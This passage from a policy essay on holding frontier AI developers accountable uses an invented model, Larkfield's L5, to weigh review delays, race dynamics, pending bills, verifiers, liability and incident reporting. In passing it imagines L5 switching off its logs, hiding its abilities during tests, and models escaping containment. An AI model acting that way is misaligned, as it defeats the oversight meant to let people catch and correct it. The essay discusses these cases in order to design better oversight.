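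Testing during development shortens the delay. If the evaluators do two weeks of their work while Larkfield is still training L5, only one week of delay remains. The cost falls to $200 million, and the review needs to reduce the chance of disaster by only 0.4 points to justify it. The evaluators would still need that last week, because further training can change how a model behaves and make earlier results unreliable.

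| Delay | Cost of the disaster | Largest cost of waiting | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | $50 billion | $600 million | 1.2 percentage points |
| One week, with earlier testing | $50 billion | $200 million | 0.4 points |
| Three weeks | $5 billion | $600 million | 12 points |
| Three weeks | $500 billion | $600 million | 0.12 points |

The estimate of harm is the weak point in this calculation. Larkfield's accountants can estimate weekly sales fairly well, but nobody has a good way to choose between $5 billion and $500 billion for the harm, and that choice changes the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay by a factor of a hundred. Using the same arithmetic, people who think an AI catastrophe is plausible will find that almost any review is worth the delay, while people who think it's a fantasy will conclude the opposite.

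The chance that a review reduces the risk is also uncertain. An evaluator who can only make recommendations reduces the risk only if Larkfield follows them. A careless review could increase the risk by persuading customers to use L5 where they otherwise wouldn't.

The calculation is also very different for the company. Suppose Larkfield receives half of the $200 million a week and would pay only $1 billion of the $50 billion, leaving the victims to bear the rest. Waiting three weeks would cost it $300 million. For the review to be worth that to Larkfield, it would have to reduce the chance of disaster by at least 30 percentage points, but the chance is only 3% to begin with. A rational company would therefore skip a review that is worthwhile for society as a whole, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the company.

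### What faster drug approval did

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same tradeoff between speed and safety for decades. It must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, so a slow review keeps good treatments from patients and a hasty one can let a dangerous drug through. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, the first of which Congress passed in 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which promises decisions by a deadline.

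The average drug approval time fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the acts.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster reviews were worth between $14 billion and $31 billion to companies and patients. It estimated that getting drugs sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. The paper calls the 56,000 figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every such withdrawal to the acts and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

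On those figures, faster review was clearly worthwhile. Drug makers gained $7 billion to $11 billion of the total, which increased their reward for developing new drugs. If AI works similarly, slow reviews will discourage some useful projects as well as delaying others.

But the estimate of harm was unreliable here too. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. Voluntary reports to the FDA suggested about 1,300 deaths. Estimates based on patients' medical records suggest at least 38,000, which would mean more than 600,000 years of life lost. That is about twice the largest benefit Philipson and colleagues found from faster review. The higher figure is disputed, and the FDA might also have approved Vioxx under the old system. Even so, one badly underestimated failure could outweigh the gains from many good decisions.

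In 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to turn out to be dangerous. Carpenter corrected his figures after the agency pointed out errors. In the corrected figures, which KFF Health News summarises in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others.

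These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes could change the result. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings in the original study and said the FDA had also missed many. A larger follow-up, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines hinder discussion late in a review.

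Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, disagreed with Carpenter's team in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they saw as errors in the data and added factors that the team had left out, and the link was then neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but small numbers and missing factors are serious criticisms whoever makes them. The danger of deadlines is best treated as plausible but unproven.

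The two sides of this dispute are easier to reconcile for AI than they look. The user fees gave the FDA money for reviews as well as a deadline. Extra staff can speed up a review without making it careless, and paying for more evaluators could do the same for AI. Like the FDA's deadline, a fixed launch date may pressure an evaluator who reports six days beforehand to keep quiet about a doubt that would take a month to investigate.

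The comparison has limits, especially for models whose weights a company publishes. Merck could stop selling Vioxx, but OpenAI can't recall copies of a model people have already downloaded. A longer review makes more sense for that kind of release than for a model that runs only on the company's own computers.

### Why careful companies cut corners

A company may want to test for longer but decide not to because it expects a rival to release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

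In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

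Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, so it also has an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1.

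If *μ* is 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does letting teams see each other's progress, because the leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind. This is a reason for caution about AI companies publishing more about their capabilities. An evaluator could avoid most of the problem by reading a company's records in confidence and publishing only the findings about safety.

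Common rules change the outcome because they slow everyone equally. With five teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2. If a rule made all five choose 0.9, every score would fall by the same amount and the most capable team would still win. The chance of disaster would drop from 80% to 10%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.18. If only one team chose 0.9 while the others stayed at 0.2, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about one in 2,000. Anthropic made a similar point when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

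The calculation also supports the strongest version of the China argument. If four teams obeyed the rule and an equally capable fifth stayed at 0.2, the fifth would win about 87% of the time. The chance of disaster would be about 71%, only slightly lower than with no rule. The rule would help much more if the team outside it were well behind.

Real companies differ somewhat from these teams because they release many models, learn from each other's mistakes and can lose customers after an accident. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a simplified race also took their opponent's previous choice into account, and that those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The result is suggestive at most, since an executive has more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment, and also has lawyers and a board.

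*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates the delay. It models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months. If all three were held to the same limit on the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

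Those percentages are much less reliable than they look. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as a scenario. His common rule also maximises the companies' own payoff and leaves out the benefits that customers would lose by waiting four more years, which are the main argument for speed. In his model, delay reduces the danger mainly because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Without that learning, a slower pace can prolong people's exposure to risky systems.

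Gan's distinction between checking safety and limiting speed is more useful than his exact figures. By his figures, if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. The Accord's audits might encourage more safety work of this kind, but each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

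Companies can't easily agree among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI. According to Austin, they have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety, since competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Trump also threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried.

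## What arrangements could keep companies accountable without relying on safety groups' goodwill or influence?

A law can hold every company to the same rule, which companies cannot safely arrange among themselves. It can also give outsiders a right to inspect, or officials a duty to act, that continues after a donor loses interest or a company changes its mind. METR has desks at Anthropic because both organisations agreed to the arrangement, whereas government examiners work inside banks under a statute, and the banks must answer their questions.

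### Licensed private inspectors

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments create a market in oversight. The government would set a required result, such as a limit on the risk of a serious accident. It would license private regulators whose methods could plausibly achieve that result, and every AI company would have to hire one and follow its rules. If a regulator's clients fell short of the required result, the government would withdraw the regulator's licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a UN scientific panel on AI now lists the idea among its options.

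Officials would then judge a handful of regulators instead of every new model. The regulators could pay experts more than a ministry can, and change their tests more quickly. But companies might hire whichever regulator was most lenient, as the plants in Gujarat seem to have done with their auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. That should work for frequent failures, such as leaks of customers' data, but it works badly for rare disasters, because a regulator that overlooks a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years.

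California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Critics mainly objected that an injured person could lose a case because a private body had approved the model. The bill did not pass that year.

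The FRONTIER Act in Congress is a stricter version. Its July 2026 U.S. House text would require a licensed verifier for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer would hire the verifier, who would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the wording first. The verifier's work would also cover models the company uses only internally.

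The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to document the problems they find. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods instead of writing one test into law.

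The company would still choose its own verifier, but only from those with a licence. Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused it. Some protection is probably necessary, because few nonprofits would risk a claim for billions of dollars, but under this rule a careless verifier would risk little except its licence.

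### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft covers much of the same ground as FRONTIER, and safety advocates quickly called it weaker. The comparison below uses FRONTIER's July text and two accounts of Anthropic's draft: Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

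| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest companies | Verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses and can remove | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Can Commerce raise standards later? | Yes; it must review its rules for safety frameworks every year | No, neither for evaluators nor for what counts as a safe model |
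| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| Grounds for blocking | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar thresholds |
| What judges do | Review a final order after it takes effect, and overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decide every question themselves, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
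| State laws on AI disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden; states and their courts also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The lack of licensing for auditors is the hardest part of Anthropic's draft to defend. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Clark's own proposal with Hadfield depended on licences to prevent this.

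The bills would also work very differently in an emergency. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has released its model L5, and its verifier decides L5 could soon help someone cause a massacre. Under FRONTIER, the verifier has to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as Larkfield receives it. Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order can replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew that order if the danger continues.

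Ignoring an order could cost Larkfield $10 million a day. That might not be enough by itself, because Larkfield's share of L5's value is $100 million a week, or about $14 million a day. But anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge before blocking L5. The judge would have to consider how blocking it would hurt Larkfield, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving L5 on sale.

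There is a reasonable argument for having a court quickly review provisional orders. Under FRONTIER, a political appointee could keep L5 off the market for 45 days before any judge could review the decision, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order of that length could cost Larkfield and its customers almost $1.3 billion. The Secretary must consult the expert Under Secretary but does not need her agreement. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from an administration that had already targeted it. Fast review would reduce the danger of a wrongful order, and Commerce could still act before a judge ruled if a disaster was imminent.

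Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft set out ideas the company had published months earlier and left out newer ones it was still working on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that circulating a bill shows legislators what you would settle for. Still, Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's language on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

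State law has been the most disputed part of FRONTIER too. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described that draft as the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The sponsors narrowed the override over the next seven weeks, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

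The July text could still have ended California's rules months before the federal ones applied. It gave no start date for overriding state laws, so the override would presumably have taken effect at once, while companies would have had up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes AI audits, called FRONTIER the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements were ready.

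By early December the debate had moved on to a revised FRONTIER Act and two stricter rivals, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.

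The SAFE AI Act depends least on private groups, but it would need a much larger government testing unit than $10 million a year could fund. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time companies may have released and replaced several generations of models.

Congress may well pass none of these bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the original FRONTIER Act waiting in committee in September, with three sponsors from each party. Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although the Democrat Lori Trahan says they are still talking. The original probably appealed to some Republicans because it would override state laws.

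### A right to look inside

FRONTIER's access rights belong to the auditors and verifiers that companies hire. A university team or a group like METR would still need Larkfield's permission to see more than the public product. A law could instead let qualified researchers apply to a regulator, which would decide whether Larkfield had to grant them access.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets researchers with no commercial interest request internal data on serious risks to society from very large social media platforms and search engines. A national regulator must approve each request. The rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Less than two months later, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the law also requires platforms to provide.

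AI companies would object that researchers might leak trade secrets or instructions for making weapons. The risk is serious, but companies already face it with their own auditors. FRONTIER lets a company require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. A regulator could impose the same conditions on researchers and reject applicants with poor security.

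Researchers who test public products need a different kind of protection, because a company can ban their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues want legislators and companies to create "safe harbours" that protect good-faith research from both. Researchers would qualify only if they followed established best practices, and they would remain responsible for real harm. A company could offer this protection immediately by changing its terms of use, but a statute would give researchers more security because the company could later change the terms back.

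Both rights depend on funding, since a right to study L5 achieves nothing if nobody can afford to do so. But if a nonprofit closed, legal access would let a university take over its work without first having to win the company's trust.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal problems that outsiders would not think to ask about. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, stayed while saying publicly that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Anthropic evidently tolerates some blunt criticism, but its staff need protection that does not depend on who runs the company.

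American law protects whistleblowers unevenly. An employee who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company is misleading investors has strong protection, and can receive 10% to 30% of the money the commission collects in a large case. Someone who reports a dangerous model may have no protection if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap, but its main protections cover only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A Larkfield engineer who was fixing the billing system when she noticed L5 switching off its logs might not qualify.

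The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors throughout a company who report serious AI dangers or violations of law. A company could not make them sign away that right. Anyone fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double their lost pay.

More than a year later, Obernolte and Trahan were still proposing whistleblower protections in their June draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act kept only the parts of that draft that concern the commerce committees, and it has no section on whistleblowers. The omission may have more to do with how Congress divides its work than with opposition.

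Companies worry that disgruntled staff will expose secrets or present an ordinary technical disagreement as a scandal. A law can address most of this concern by protecting confidential reports to officials without protecting every leak to a newspaper. But the office that receives the reports needs AI experts who can understand them. Without them, an engineer who reports a fault in L5's training may risk her career without getting the fault investigated.

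### Making companies pay for harm

Liability law lets victims recover their losses from the company that caused them, which gives companies a reason to prevent harm. It works poorly if the harm is greater than the company can pay for, so some laws also require insurance. The insurer then has its own reason to inspect the company, and can charge it more for taking risks.

Larkfield's three-week review of L5 shows how much insurance this might take. The review costs Larkfield $300 million in delayed sales and reduces the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the law requires $10 billion of cover, the review reduces Larkfield's premium by 1.2% of $10 billion, or $120 million, so Larkfield would still save money by skipping it. The cover would have to reach $25 billion for the premium reduction to match the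 cost of the review.

If the evaluators did most of their work during development, the delay would shrink to one week and cost Larkfield $100 million. The $120 million saving would then cover that cost. Compulsory insurance therefore works much better alongside rules that make outside testing quick.

Insurers may refuse to cover an AI disaster because nobody knows how to price one that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, and want governments to decide promptly whether to allow it. They also suggest that governments buy only from frontier companies with explicit cover. Nuclear power offers a partial answer to the pricing problem. American operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits what operators owe beyond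 that. The limit made insurance possible but leaves part of the risk with the public.

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a law against OpenAI after the July break-in. In Europe, a new product liability directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume a defect when proving one would be excessively difficult. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025 after failing to get agreement, and AI companies would probably fight a strong American liability law too.

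### Reporting incidents to a public body

FRONTIER would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody got hurt, unlike under California's law. If the Medicare breach qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August 2026, which was 26 days before it emailed the Australian agency.

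However, the report would have gone to an American official. The bill doesn't require a company to tell the victim, so Services Australia might not have heard any sooner. Adding a duty to notify the affected organisation would fix this fairly easily.

The bill also lets members of the public report incidents, an option that the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki could have used. The Under Secretary must review reports from companies but does not have to review those from the public. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the companies' reports and could sue over violations, so a state could still act if a federal official was too friendly with a company. The public would get much less information, because the first yearly summary would not be published until January 2028 and would not name the companies.

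Companies may report less candidly if every report leads to a fine or bad publicity. American aviation handles this by separating minor mistakes from accidents. Pilots send confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. AI could have both kinds of system, as long as companies couldn't use the confidential one to hide a break-in.

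OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building an alternative, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Austin reports that it will coordinate incident reporting and testing before release, and that the companies modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Unlike that body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, the new authority has no public agency overseeing it. The companies also fund it, so it could stop receiving reports whenever they lost interest. A law could make it more durable by giving a public agency the power to approve its rules and inspect its work.

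### Asking the public

Every design so far leaves the decisions to companies, experts or officials. Austin objects that a handful of executives and officials now make them in private, and argues that any replacement must be representative as well as transparent and accountable. The polls she cites found that 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 63% favour a pause in developing AI and building data centres. If she is right, replacing the executives with METR or Encode would not be enough, since nobody elected those groups either.

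FRONTIER would require Commerce to follow the ordinary process of publishing draft rules, inviting comments from anyone and considering them before finalising the rules. Companies and organised groups usually write the most detailed comments, for the reasons Olson gave in the 1960s.

A citizens' assembly avoids this problem by choosing people at random, as courts do with juries. Ireland brought together 99 citizens to consider its ban on abortion, among other subjects. They heard from experts and campaigners and recommended allowing abortion, and voters agreed to lift the ban in a 2018 referendum. AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, but the company decided what to do with the answers.

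A randomly chosen assembly could recommend a limit on the catastrophic risk that companies may take. FRONTIER's test requires weighing benefits against that risk, and no expert can settle how many deaths a useful product is worth. The law could make Commerce follow the assembly's limit or explain publicly why not. Critics doubt that a random group can judge whether L5 hides its abilities during tests, but the assembly wouldn't need to judge that to set a limit. Companies would probably resist a binding limit, and legislators may not want to give up the decision. An assembly also takes months, so it could set a limit for the next few years but could not review each launch.

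### Who can say no?

The October 2026 paper *Who Can Say No?* starts with something smaller than a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company, investor and government involved in frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is responsible for approving it?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
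3. What will the organisation do once AI is creating new AI too quickly for people to review?

A proper answer must name a person, give a date and include a number that others can measure. It must also describe a power to stop work and say whether anyone has used or tested it. Rather than just saying that it takes safety seriously, Larkfield would have to say, for example, that its head of research can halt L5's training, has had this power since March and has never used it.

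The paper proposes a measure for each question. Companies would record who made each important decision, and who objected, before acting on it. An outside supervisor working inside each company could stop a few specified actions, such as releasing a model above a certain capability level. Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. If Larkfield's L5 took five months to build and two to check, but its successor took two to build and three to check, the company might be starting new models before anyone understood the last one.

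Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the supervisor with a bank examiner. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have access, but the researchers find that they lack an examiner's secure funding, formal steps for escalating concerns and power to act. Under the researchers' proposal, all the companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so no company could dismiss its own supervisor. They acknowledge that powers don't help if supervisors fail to use them. Switzerland's banking regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without taking its strongest measures, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

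A company could begin by publishing its answers next week. It could then give the supervisor a contractual right to stop things, and legislators could eventually make this compulsory. Until then, the company could decline to renew the contract. New York's banks followed a similar path, inspecting each other through a private clearing house before the United States had a central bank. The paper draws on fifty older safeguards, from football referees to missile inspections, and finds that almost all began with one small rule. But most of the fifty are probably familiar because they lasted, so they are weak evidence of how often small first steps fail.

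A different risk of naming a decision-maker is that managers could become defensive, much as surgeons can improve their record by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge managers by whether they considered the evidence and answered objections, even if the decision turned out badly.

The paper argues more broadly for a "polycentric" system, in which several partly independent centres watch one another and no single body controls frontier AI. Companies can publish who holds each power, legislatures can attach conditions to defence budgets, and investors can demand answers before investing. If one centre weakens or falls under a company's influence, the others can still act. This is a good reason to combine several of the designs in this section, but only if the centres are independent. If they all rely on the same few evaluators, they will miss the same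 faults. Each centre may also become less careful because it assumes another is watching, as state inspectors seem to have done where river groups were active.

The table assumes that legislators pass each design in a strong form.

| Design | Setting standards | Getting information | Judging it | Telling the public | Imposing consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Yes, through the licensing agency | Yes | Yes | Partly, with redactions | Only if an official can act on their findings |
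| Researchers' rights | No | Yes, if someone funds the research | Partly | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No | Rarely, since most reports go to officials | Only for retaliation |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Partly, through insurers' conditions | Partly, through insurers and lawsuits | Yes, mostly after harm | Partly, if a case reaches trial | Yes, mostly after harm |
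| Incident reporting | No | Yes, after an incident | Partly | Only if the public body publishes | Only for failing to report |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes, on acceptable risk | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outside supervisor who can stop a launch | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, before harm |
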